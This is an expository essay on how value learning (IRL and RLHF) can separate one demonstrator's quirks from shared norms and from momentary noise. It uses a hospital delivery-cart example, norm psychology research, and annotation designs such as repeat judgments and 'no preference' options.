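# Telling Personal Quirks from Shared Norms When Learning Values from Few People

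## What a demonstration can and cannot show about values

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour and choices, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person called the demonstrator performs a task, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains the person's actions. A reward function gives a numerical score to each way the task can go. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare or rate outputs, most often those of a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs as the annotators would, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores.

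A few people usually stand in for many, and some of what they do regularly is particular to them. Suppose a hospital wants a self-driving delivery cart, and five members of staff demonstrate by steering one down the same corridor. All five stop where another corridor crosses, and one of them also hugs the left wall on every run. Most people would guess that stopping is normal practice at the hospital and that hugging the wall is one driver's habit. That guess depends entirely on having seen the other four drivers, because in the wall-hugger's runs alone, both behaviors appear every time and seem deliberate.

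### Rewards, trajectories and comparisons

Most IRL methods can be understood from a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a run, or trajectory, which is the full sequence of positions and actions from start to finish. For the cart, take the number of crossings driven through without stopping, the average distance from the left wall in metres, and the minutes taken. Write these as a list φ(τ) for the trajectory τ, and write w for a matching list of weights. The reward is then

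R(τ) = w · φ(τ),

each feature times its weight, added up. With weights of −5, −2 and −1, a run that stops at the crossing, stays half a metre from the wall and takes three minutes scores 0 − 1 − 3 = −4. The same run a metre further out scores −6. A run close to the wall that skips the stop and saves half a minute scores −8.5.

IRL works backwards from runs to weights, so it needs a rule that links reward to behaviour. A common choice, maximum-entropy IRL, makes the probability of a run grow exponentially with its reward:

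P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over every run the corridor allows. (This form assumes that the cart goes where the driver steers it.) Under the weights above, the run by the wall is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the run a metre further out. The algorithm picks the weights that make the observed runs as probable as possible, and at that point the average features the model predicts match the averages in the demonstrations. The rule leaves room for momentary noise, the variation that would not recur if the same person faced the same choice again. A driver who drifts towards the middle on one run has not necessarily changed their mind about walls.

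Comparisons go through nearly the same formula. In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a score s, and the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between the scores:

log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = s(A) − s(B).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The trajectory rule becomes exactly this model when there are only two runs and the score is the reward. Reward models for language models compute the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The difficulty that follows is the same for drivers and annotators.

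### One driver, two unknowns

Write the weights of person i as

wᵢ = μ + δᵢ.

Here μ is the shared part, the weights common to a named population, such as the staff who move carts in this hospital. The personal part, or quirk, is δᵢ, which is person i's stable departure from the shared part. Person i produces a run τ with probability proportional to exp((μ + δᵢ) · φ(τ)), where the exponential accounts for momentary noise.

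Now keep only one driver. Choose any list of numbers c, add it to the shared part and subtract it from the personal part:

(μ + c) + (δ₁ − c) = μ + δ₁.

Adding any number c to the shared weight and subtracting it from the personal weight leaves their sum unchanged, so every run keeps the same probability and the fit to the data is identical. If the driver's weight on distance from the wall is −2, the shared part could be −2 and the personal part 0, or the reverse. The shared part could also be +3 and the personal part −5, which would mean that people in the hospital generally like the middle of the corridor and this driver strongly dislikes it. Recording ten thousand more runs would give a very precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how it divides into shared and personal parts. In statistical terms, the sum is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine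 it, but its two components are not.

Adding more drivers only partly solves this problem. With five, the difference between any two people's weights equals the difference between their quirks, whatever c is, so the data show that one driver treats the wall differently from the rest. But adding c to μ and subtracting it from all five quirks still leaves the fit unchanged. Separating the shared part from the quirks therefore requires a convention, normally that the quirks average to zero across the group. This is reasonable with five drivers, and it makes the shared part roughly the average driver's weights. With one driver, it forces the quirk to be zero, so wall-hugging is treated as a value of the whole hospital.

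The alternative is a prior, an assumption about how large shared and personal weights tend to be before anyone has driven anywhere. Suppose shared weights scatter around zero with variance A, and quirks with variance B, both in the familiar bell shape. Once the driver's total weight w₁ is known exactly, the best estimate of the shared part is

A / (A + B) × w₁.

With A = 4 and B = 1, the analysis attributes 80% of the −2 to the hospital and 20% to the driver, and it would split any other number the same way. The variance of the shared weight never falls below AB / (A + B), here 0.8, however long the driver keeps driving. Using a different ratio for each feature, with crossings mostly shared and walls mostly personal, makes the answer agree with common sense, but only because someone used common sense to choose the ratios.

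### Lack of skill, constraints and local custom

The driver's weights may not describe what the driver cares about, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. *Data for IRL*, a write-up of a summer research project on what value learning needs from its data, describes several ways the inference can fail when the demonstrator plans badly, holds false beliefs, or acts on something the features leave out. In one example, a person takes the long route because they don't know about the shortcut, and an algorithm that assumes they knew infers that something along the long route must be attractive.

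Lack of skill causes the same kind of error in the corridor. A driver who cannot keep a heavy cart straight may use the wall as a guide rail, and an algorithm that assumes competent steering will infer that the driver prefers to be near the wall. If the cart is hard enough to steer, all five drivers will end up along the wall, and the algorithm will count their shared lack of skill as a shared value.

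A constraint of the situation is just as easy to misread as a value. Perhaps parked beds fill the right half of the corridor during one driver's shift, and the features do not include beds. Perhaps everyone stops at the crossing because an automatic door there takes four seconds to open. The second case is worse because all the drivers would agree, and agreement would naturally be taken as evidence of a norm. *Data for IRL* gives a controlled example in which an agent fetches a key from one corner to open a chest in another. The features do not record whether the agent holds the key, and maximum-entropy IRL wrongly assigns reward along the path.

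A habit can also be the custom of a subgroup. The wall-hugger may be the only night porter among the five, and night porters may all keep left so that the cleaning machines can pass. The habit would then be a quirk among the five drivers but shared among the night staff, so the shared part needs a named population. Psychologists call rules that apply only within a particular group parochial norms. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people can infer from examples alone whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of an unfamiliar rule, sampled from one of two made-up groups, and asked whether the rule bound only that group or others as well. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, while the five- and six-year-olds extended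 the rule to everybody regardless.

The statistics behind such a judgment are simple. Take two groups of equal size and suppose violations turn up at random among the people a rule binds. If the rule binds everyone, the chance that four violations all come from one particular group is 1 in 16. If it binds only that group, the chance is 1. Four violations from that group therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1, but a single violation favours it by only 2 to 1, which a fairly mild prior for the broader rule can outweigh.

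### A norm and a common habit

Suppose the hospital has ruled all of this out. The drivers are skilled, the door is fast, the five are a fair sample, and each of them really puts a large negative weight on rolling through the crossing. The shared part then contains a preference for stopping, but the hospital may still not have a norm of stopping, meaning a standard that people hold and expect one another to follow.

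The definition that many researchers use comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, points out that a purely behavioural account could not tell a shared criterion of fairness from the collective morning habit of brushing one's teeth. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. The formal definition in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, puts the difference in what people expect. A rule R is a social norm in a population, for a certain type of situation, if enough of its members know that R exists and applies there, and prefer to follow it on condition that

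- they believe enough others follow it (empirical expectations), and
- they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and may be ready to punish or reward them accordingly (normative expectations).

*Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes a normative expectation as a second-order belief, a belief about what other people think ought to happen. For some people this expectation is enough to make them follow a norm, while others also need the possibility of sanctions. The chapter reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. Stopping at the crossing fits well enough, because the driver loses time but protects whoever is coming the other way. Bicchieri would call a rule that everybody keeps left a convention, because once others keep left, each driver wants to do so anyway.

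This definition requires only a conditional preference, so a population can have a norm that its members are not currently following. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and thereby create a duty to repay it. The norm of reciprocity shaped what they did, but an observer counting acts of reciprocity would have found very few. Prohibitions are also hard to infer from behavior, because when a prohibition works, the forbidden act rarely occurs, and its absence could have other causes.

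Five drivers who stop may share a norm, or each may simply want not to hit anyone. To tell which, we would need to know whether they would still stop if they thought nobody else did and nobody minded. *Data for IRL* suggests approximating this test by watching the same person in several contexts to see whether the behaviour disappears in some of them. A driver who doesn't stop at three in the morning, with nobody about, may stop at other times for other people's sake. Stopping in an empty corridor is weaker evidence that a driver isn't following a norm because, as Bicchieri stresses, people often comply automatically, without weighing who is watching.

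Better evidence comes from how people respond to each other's behaviour, because a rebuke provides information that watching people comply, however often, does not. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, give the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees one person carry a tray to the far end of the room and must work out whether that person likes returning trays or is following a rule. Their model treats desires as individual and norms as shared by everyone present, so observations of several people all help to infer the norm. They presented two such stories, one about trays and one about litter, to 200 American adults. Respondents thought a norm less likely when the character left the tray, and more likely again when a bystander then asked for it to be returned. The litter story produced the same pattern.

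The evidence for the model itself is more mixed. In the litter story, its fullest version, in which norms affect desires and also affect actions directly, correlated with people's judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a version with desires alone. In the tray story, both versions correlated at 0.94. Respondents clearly reasoned about norms in both stories, since their estimates changed when the bystander spoke, but the tray data do little to show how they reasoned.

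### What three-year-olds make of a single action

Children have to solve this problem with very little data. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes their task as distinguishing generally prescribed or prohibited actions, such as hitting someone, from idiosyncratic ones, such as petting a dog. Two papers from Tomasello's group, published five years apart, examined what children do after seeing one person do one odd thing.

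Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello tested 64 three-year-olds in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011). In each of four tasks, an adult performed a made-up action on unfamiliar objects. In one, he pushed a block across a Styrofoam board with a suction head until it dropped into a gutter. The child then had a turn, after a neutral remark that they could have the objects now. Finally, a hand puppet reached the same result differently, in this example by tilting the board so that the block slid down. The experimenters counted the tasks in which the child objected.

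Nobody used words like "should" or "right" when showing the action. The adult's manner varied in two ways, with 16 children in each of the four combinations. He either addressed the child by name and made eye contact, or sat at a separate table and ignored everyone. He also either handled the objects as if he recognised them and knew what one does with them, or looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up on the spot.

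Whether the adult addressed the child made no difference to how often children objected, but whether he seemed to know the action made a large difference. Children objected in an average of 2.47 tasks out of four when he seemed to know it and 1.13 when he seemed to invent it. Among children who only overheard the knowing adult, 14 of 16 objected at least once. Children also copied the knowing adult more faithfully, but a tendency to defend whatever they had copied does not fully explain the difference. On trials where the child had copied the action in full, the objection rate was still 70% after the knowing adult and 42% after the improvising one.

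Children still objected on roughly a quarter of trials when the adult had improvised. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested how little it takes to prompt such objections, in two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each. This time the adult always appeared to be improvising. She performed the action as a demonstration for the child, deliberately but for herself, or by accident with an "Oops!". In one experiment the objects came out of her own bag. In the other they were junk from a rubbish bag, such as a damaged snail shell that she pushed along with a piece of wood, so that neither the objects nor the setting hinted at a proper way to use them. The mean number of tasks with an objection, out of four, was as follows.

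| How the adult acted | Objects from her own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, for herself | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The two deliberate conditions did not differ reliably from each other, but together they differed from the accidental one in both experiments (p = .022 and p = .025). The children used intention as their cue, and at three they already filtered out accidental actions, one of the things an observer can mistake for a value.

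Each condition had only 16 children, and objections were far from universal. A score of 0.81 out of four means that children who watched a stranger deliberately push a snail shell objected, on average, about one time in five. The counts also include milder interventions than "that's wrong", such as telling the puppet to use the other tool or telling on it. All the children had met a puppet that made mistakes in the warm-up games, which may have increased protest in every condition but cannot explain why accidents drew so little. So some three-year-olds sometimes treat one person's whim as a rule for everyone, and they do so much more often when the person looks practised.

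That last cue, looking practised, can tell a learner that a way of acting is established rather than improvised. It can't distinguish a public convention from a personal quirk, because someone who has kept close to the left wall for ten years also looks practised. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello acknowledge that the adult's familiarity could have come from individual experience alone, and they leave open whether the children took it as a sign of convention.

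### Is this an error?

On the individual trial, the children were plainly mistaken, since they enforced a rule about snail shells that existed neither in the adult's head nor in German culture. Whether assuming a rule is a bad policy depends on how often the deliberate, slightly pointless things that adults do in front of children are conventional, as greetings and table manners are. If the share is high, a child who assumes a rule and corrects it later will learn faster than one who waits to see a second person do the same thing. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) suggest roughly this in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, where they propose that inferring too many norms may help children pick up many practices quickly.

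Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, is unconvinced by such explanations. Her review collects evidence that people of all ages confuse what is common with what is required. Children between 4 and 13, told that a group usually listens to one kind of music, disapprove of a member who listens to another. Adults in 30 European countries tend to rate questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they think them. Heyes objects that calling this overshooting adaptive is a fudge unless one says in which conditions it was beneficial and shows that people overshoot in those conditions today. Her objection seems right, because the case for a sensible prior depends on the share of adult actions that are conventional, which none of these studies measured.

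There is some evidence on the related question of how widely people think a rule applies once they know it exists. The meta-analysis *Is children's norm learning rational?* pooled 40 effects from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 and compared their judgments with what the evidence in each study made most probable, rather than with chance, as earlier work had done. The children's inferences were either statistically appropriate or tilted towards concluding that a rule applies to everyone. Partington and colleagues found the same tilt when they compared adults and children with a Bayesian model that had a neutral prior. They also remark that most rules across history and cultures have applied to less than everyone, and give cashiers and cash registers as one example. The tilt would be good calibration if most rules applied to everyone, so by their account it goes in the wrong direction.

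A more defensible prior would differ by subject matter, and infants seem to have the beginnings of one. According to the studies that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, infants around their first birthday expect different people to use the same names for objects and to use tools in the same way, but do not expect different people to like the same things. These expectations are only about what others will do, not yet about what they should do. Still, they amount to a separate ratio of A to B for each kind of feature, high for words and tools and low for tastes. The formula for a single driver requires such a ratio, which has to come from outside the data.

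Some researchers deliberately build the assumption of shared norms into artificial agents. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), each simulated agent has its own reward, minus the expected penalty for breaking the norms it has come to believe in. A newcomer assumes that one set of norms binds everybody and that people rarely break them, but starts with little belief in any particular norm. It raises that belief when it sees others pass up something they would want, such as apples in a neighbour's territory. The newcomers learned the local rules with orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions. But the experienced agents started out with strong beliefs in a common set of norms, so the assumption was true by design. The result is therefore little evidence about what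 happens when one resident has a private rule, which can also make that resident appear to be giving something up, as when a driver takes the slow line along the wall.

Wrong guesses also have different consequences for a child and a cart. A child who decides that snail shells must be pushed with wood will soon meet people who do otherwise, and can easily drop the belief. A cart that learned from one driver may be used in fifty corridors with its weights fixed, so it can't correct a mistake in the same way. If it is to start from the child's assumption that one person's behavior reflects a shared norm, it needs at least a second driver to learn from.

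## Collecting data that separate personal taste from momentary noise

A second driver shows that people differ, but one run each can't show whether the difference would last. Suppose the hospital films two runs, one close to the left wall and one down the middle of the corridor, and asks staff which is better. Seven in ten pick the middle. The same result could occur if the other three in ten always prefer the wall, in which case a cart could learn to serve both groups, or if many of the staff would answer differently next week.

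Whether anyone can tell such cases apart depends on four choices about how to collect the data:

1. Record who gave each label. An arbitrary ID number is enough and costs almost nothing, but nobody can add it afterwards.
2. Have several people judge the same items. If every person sees different runs, a difference between two people may only be a difference between the runs.
3. Have each person judge some items twice, to see how often people contradict themselves.
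4. Allow the answer "no preference", so that people without a view don't have to invent one.

The order roughly reflects cost and which steps depend on others. For example, a repeated judgment can't help separate taste from noise if nobody can match it to the same person's earlier one.

### What anonymous forced choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what each kind of data can determine. Their model takes one comparison at a time. Code a choice of the middle as +1 and a choice of the wall as −1. If person i could answer the same question over and over with no memory of earlier answers, the answers would average out at some number mᵢ. Someone who always picks the middle has an mᵢ of 1, someone who picks it three times in four has 0.5, and someone who is equally likely to pick either has 0. Three quantities then describe the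 population:

- the average preference m̄, which is the mean of mᵢ over people
- the persistent disagreement V, which is the variance of mᵢ over people
- the no-preference share u, which is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form offered it.

When the form insists on a choice, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin.

Anonymous forced choices fix the average preference and nothing else. The chance that a randomly chosen person picks the middle is (1 + m̄)/2, so a 70% share means that m̄ = 0.4. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

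u ≤ 1 − |m̄| and V ≤ 1 − u − m̄².

With m̄ = 0.4, persistent disagreement could range from 0 (if everyone picks the middle on 70% of occasions) to 0.84 (if 70% of people always pick it and 30% never do). The share of people with no preference could range from 0 to 60%.

An even split makes the problem easiest to see. Three very different populations produce it:

| Population | Choose the middle | Contradict themselves when asked again | Answer "no preference" when allowed |
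|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer the middle and half the wall | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An anonymous forced-choice survey yields only the column of 50s, however many people fill it in. Any procedure that uses only this column to decide between two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Telling all three apart requires both repeating questions to the same people, which identifies the population split into two camps, and offering a "no preference" option, which identifies the indifferent one.

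### Disagreement between people and within one person

Repeats measure persistent disagreement through a simple subtraction. Two answers coded as +1 or −1 multiply to +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so

P(two answers differ) = (1 − average product) / 2.

For two randomly chosen people, who answer independently, the average product is m̄². For one person asked twice, the answers are independent once we know who the person is, so their product averages mᵢ². Averaged over the population, mᵢ² equals m̄² + V, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore

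disagreement between people = (1 − m̄²) / 2

disagreement within a person = (1 − m̄² − V) / 2

and the first minus the second is V/2.

Suppose two members of staff disagree about the runs 40% of the time, and one person asked twice gives a different answer 15% of the time. Persistent disagreement, V, is twice the 25-point gap, or 0.5. Lasting differences between people account for 25 of the 40 points of disagreement, and the other 15 would remain even if everyone had the same tendencies. These numbers fit a population in which 77% of people lean towards the middle and 23% towards the wall, with each person choosing their preferred side 92% of the time. Other mixtures fit equally well, since V is only a variance and does not determine the number of groups.

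The repeats also only partly determine the share of answers that reflect no preference. A person who has no preference and tosses a coin will contradict themselves half the time, so the 15% contradiction rate could come entirely from real but wavering preferences, or entirely from coin tosses on 30% of answers.

### When the second answer is not a fresh one

The subtraction assumes that the second answer is a new draw from the same person's tendencies. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If staff copied a quarter of their earlier answers from memory, a true within-person disagreement of 20% would show up as 15%, and the estimate of V would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. In the worst case, everyone chooses their first answer by coin toss and repeats it from memory. Nobody contradicts themselves, so the estimate of V is 1, its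 highest possible value, even though the population has no lasting preferences. Saravanan and colleagues do not model memory and assume that repeats are independent.

A passing mood has a similar effect when both answers come from the same shift, because a tired porter is tired both times. A longer gap reduces the effects of memory and mood, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate of V. No interval avoids both errors, so it would be worth trying two different intervals.

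*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on how consistent people's choices are after three days. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past queries. One reply in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

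That is a lot of inconsistency. Two people can disagree at most half the time on average, so if within-person disagreement really were 32%, V could not exceed 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and it is larger still because they came from only ten people. Some of the 32% may also be judgments that moved to "about the same" without switching sides. There is also no between-person figure to subtract the 32% from, because everyone judged replies to their own queries.

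Some datasets contain repeats by accident. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where one annotator had given different scores to identical content. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The 1 is plainly right, and the annotator probably hadn't read the reply carefully when giving it 47. The paper attributes only one case, 2% of the total, to a real attitude that had not yet settled. Because the search picked out inconsistent ratings, it can't show how common they are, but it suggests that much of what looks like a change of mind is inattention.

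Planned repeats are better, provided the analyst measures agreement in the same way within and between people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about what a robot should do, has participants tick every action they find appropriate in a scene and then annotate the same 20 scenes again. It measures agreement between two participants by the overlap in the actions they ticked, but it measures consistency within a participant by checking, action by action, whether the decision was the same both times. An action that nobody ever ticks raises the consistency score but doesn't affect the overlap, so subtracting one from the other would mix taste with a difference in scoring.

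One way to keep people from simply remembering their earlier answers is to never ask the same question twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes asking a person to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, then checking that the answers aren't circular. This is clever but a weaker test than repeating a question. Someone answering at random would give circular answers 25% of the time (two of the eight possible patterns), but would contradict themselves on a repeated question 50% of the time. The proposal is also theoretical, with the empirical test left for later.

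### Allowing "no preference"

With a "no preference" button, the no-preference share is the fraction of people who press it, and the average preference is the share who choose the middle minus the share who choose the wall. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) used a similar option, "about the same". A forced choice would have recorded each of these as a preference.

Forcing those answers does the least damage when undecided people really do choose at random. If they pick the middle with probability λ instead, the average of the observed answers becomes

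m̄ + (2λ − 1)u.

Suppose 30% of answers come from people who have no preference and always click on the run on the left of the screen. If the middle run is always on the left, its share rises by 15 percentage points, and an analyst who doesn't know λ can no longer recover even the average preference. Shuffling the two runs every time they appear solves this problem, because people who always click left then choose each run about equally often. Shuffling doesn't help with people who settle ties in favour of the faster run. If they do so every time, their tie-breaking habit will look like a persistent preference in the repeats.

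A single button also combines two different answers. A porter may find two runs equally good, or may be unable to weigh a fast run that skips the stop against a slow one that doesn't. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare" reveal how often people give each answer, whereas one button gives only the total. They also show that offering the button on both occasions reveals whether some people consistently press it more readily than others, and whether those people tend to favor one side when they do choose. Without this check, a careful annotator and a lazy one can look the same.

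Training can still use these answers. The Davidson model extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving ties their own probability, which is highest when the two scores are equal and falls as they move apart. One extra parameter sets how common ties are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

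### Averaging, personalising or asking

Once estimates of V and u are available, Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for acting on them. Choose a threshold for each, and then, for each comparison:

- if u is above its threshold, ask for richer feedback or hold off from deciding
- if u is at or below its threshold and V is above its own, personalise
- if both are at or below their thresholds, average the answers and treat the disagreement as noise.

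The no-preference share comes first because neither averaging nor personalising makes much sense when many people have no view. The paper's simulations use thresholds of 0.15. With those thresholds, the worked example seems to call for personalising, since V = 0.5. But the repeats show only that u is between 0 and 0.3, so asking could equally be the right action. The hospital can't choose between the two until it adds the button.

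The rule can miss rare quirks because V measures how far the population is split, and a rare quirk hardly splits it. If a fraction p of people always choose the wall and everyone else always chooses the middle, V = 4p(1 − p). When one person in five chooses the wall, V is 0.64, far above the threshold. When only one in a hundred does, V is 0.04, and the rule averages that person's choices away as noise even though they are perfectly consistent. At a threshold of 0.15, this happens to any consistent minority smaller than about 4%. Finding such people requires checking each person's repeated choices as well as the population total.

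A high V does not always justify personalising, either. Saravanan and colleagues note that persistent disagreement may come from different values or, for example, from two annotators consistently reading the instructions differently. Ambiguous requests are a common source of disagreement in language-model data. Even if a driver persistently dislikes stopping at the crossing, the hospital should not give that driver a cart that goes straight through. The rule separates lasting differences from passing ones, but the hospital has to decide which lasting differences its carts should accommodate.

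### How many labels this takes

The paper's guarantee for choosing the right action is demanding. Let g be the margin, the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the chance of any mistake that one is willing to accept. It is enough to collect, for each comparison,

c / g² × ln(6Q / δ)

labels, where c is 32 for repeat pairs, 128 for single forced choices and 2 for labels with a "no preference" option. For one comparison, a margin of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 3,800 repeat pairs, 15,300 single labels and 240 labels with the option. No hospital will ask that many people about two runs down a corridor.

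These numbers are conservative because they hold for any population and because the proof requires estimates within half the margin. Judged by ordinary standard errors, less data can be enough. In the example with 40% and 15%, 100 repeat pairs and 500 single labels would estimate V with a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from 0.15. If only five drivers each answer twice, their repeat pairs alone contribute a standard error of more than 0.3, which is too large to tell those values apart reliably.

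The paper's simulations fall between these extremes. They use 360 artificial comparisons, divided equally among those where the right action is to average (V and u both 0.02), to personalise (V = 0.35) and to ask (u = 0.35). The three groups have the same set of average preferences, so single forced choices cannot distinguish them. Each comparison has 512 single labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and as many labels with the "no preference" option. A rule that uses only the single labels does no better than chance. Adding the repeats identifies the comparisons that call for personalising but misclassifies those that call for asking. Adding the "no preference" labels instead identifies the comparisons that call for asking but cannot separate the other two groups. Only a rule that uses all three kinds of data identifies all three groups.

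Even with 64 repeat pairs, however, the paper's variance formula gives V a standard error of about 0.13 for comparisons where the right action is to average. The true V for these comparisons is 0.02, which is only 0.13, or about one standard error, below the threshold, so roughly 15% of them would fall on the wrong side. The simulated annotators also satisfy every assumption of the model, including perfect forgetting, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how real people behave.

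A small study therefore has to pool data across items. Five drivers who each judge 60 pairs of runs twice supply 300 repeat pairs, which is enough to estimate the average V over those 60 questions but not to identify which questions divide people. The estimate also describes these five drivers far better than it describes the hospital, because the study sampled only five people.

Two details of the calculation matter when numbers are small. First, between-person disagreement must be calculated for each item separately and then averaged. Suppose everyone agrees about every pair of runs, but the better run is option A in half of the pairs and option B in the rest. Pooling all the answers gives 50% disagreement between people and none within them, so V appears to be 1 when it is really 0. Second, the paper's simplest estimator squares the observed average preference, which makes V too low by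 (1 − m̄²)/n with one label from each of n people. In the earlier example, that is 0.16 with five people. Counting how many of the ten possible pairs of people disagree removes the error.

### What linked labels and three-way comparisons add

From anonymous data, we can learn how often people choose one option over another on average, but not how strongly they feel, which is often what a reward model should represent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved that if there are at least two types of people with different rewards, it is impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons which option has the higher average reward.

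Two hospitals can produce identical survey results even though the average reward favours a different option in each. Suppose that in the first, 80% of staff prefer the middle by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so each of them picks it 73% of the time. The other 20% prefer the wall by six points and almost never pick the middle. The middle wins 58.5% of comparisons overall, but the average reward favours the wall, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. In the second hospital, everybody prefers the middle by 0.34 points, so it also wins 58.5% of comparisons, but there the average reward favours the middle.

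Shirali and colleagues also show that anonymous data do not allow a consistent estimate of how much rewards vary between people, at least for methods that fit a model by minimising an average loss, which covers most of machine learning. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate estimate. They train a model to predict the chance that one person picks a given option in each of two comparisons, then use the same comparison for both. This yields the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is V/4 in the notation used here. Dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve gives an approximate variance of rewards.

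The two labels in this method can be about different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice and memory of earlier answers is not a problem. However, the model must extrapolate from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones, and any error in that extrapolation also affects the estimate. Even so, the method is a strong reason to keep annotator IDs in any dataset, including one with no planned repeats.

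Asking people to compare three options at once also gives several linked judgments from one person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons of two options are not enough to recover hidden groups with different preferences, and that comparisons of three can be. For example, staff could be shown a third run, halfway between the wall and the middle. In one hospital, half the staff rank the runs wall, halfway, middle, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another hospital, half rank them halfway, wall, middle, and the other half rank those in reverse. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50 in both hospitals. But when staff choose a favourite among all three, nobody in the first hospital chooses the halfway run, while half the staff in the second do.

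A single ranking from each person doesn't separate taste from noise. Staff who switched at random between two opposite rankings from day to day would produce the same data as two permanent camps. Saravanan and colleagues suggest first using repeats to establish that a persistent component exists, then using rankings to find the groups within it.

### Ratings and variance components

Many studies collect ratings on a scale, and the same logic applies to them in a slightly different form. If several people rate several items more than once, each rating is a sum:

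rating = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + residual.

The item term, which is the shared part, is how much higher or lower everyone rates a particular run. The rater term is how generous a person is overall. The rater-by-item term is how much more or less a person likes a run than their general generosity and the run's general appeal would predict, so it holds most of what we would call taste. The residual is momentary noise. The variance of each term is called a variance component, and comparing these components shows how much each term contributes to the differences in the ratings. Unless people rate the same run more than once, we can't separate the rater-by-item term from the residual, so we can't tell taste from noise.

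Two correlations give a quick version of the same analysis. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings of the same items is roughly the proportion of variance that is either shared or personal. The correlation between two people's ratings of those items is roughly the shared proportion alone. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives the share of variance due to personal taste, much as the gap in disagreement did for choices.

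One experiment tried this on three kinds of picture chosen to give different results. About 40 people rated the beauty of 50 faces on a seven-point scale, another 40 rated 50 computer-generated objects, and 44 rated 50 grids of randomly coloured squares. Everyone rated every picture in their set twice. The last three columns below show the rough calculation applied to the correlations.

| Pictures | Within-rater correlation | Between-rater correlation | Shared | Personal | Noise |
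|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

People disagree with one another about both objects and random patterns, so measuring only agreement between people would make the two look alike. The repeats show that people have stable tastes in objects but almost none in random patterns. Memory may have inflated the figures for faces and objects, because the second round followed directly after the first, although it evidently had little effect on the figures for patterns.

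The rater term is harder to interpret, because it was large even for the random patterns, where people's judgments of particular pictures were close to worthless. A high average may mean that someone likes everything more, or only that they tend to click towards the top of the scale. Analysts disagree about whether to count it as taste, but the answer doesn't matter for a cart that has to choose between runs, since adding a point to every run leaves their order unchanged.

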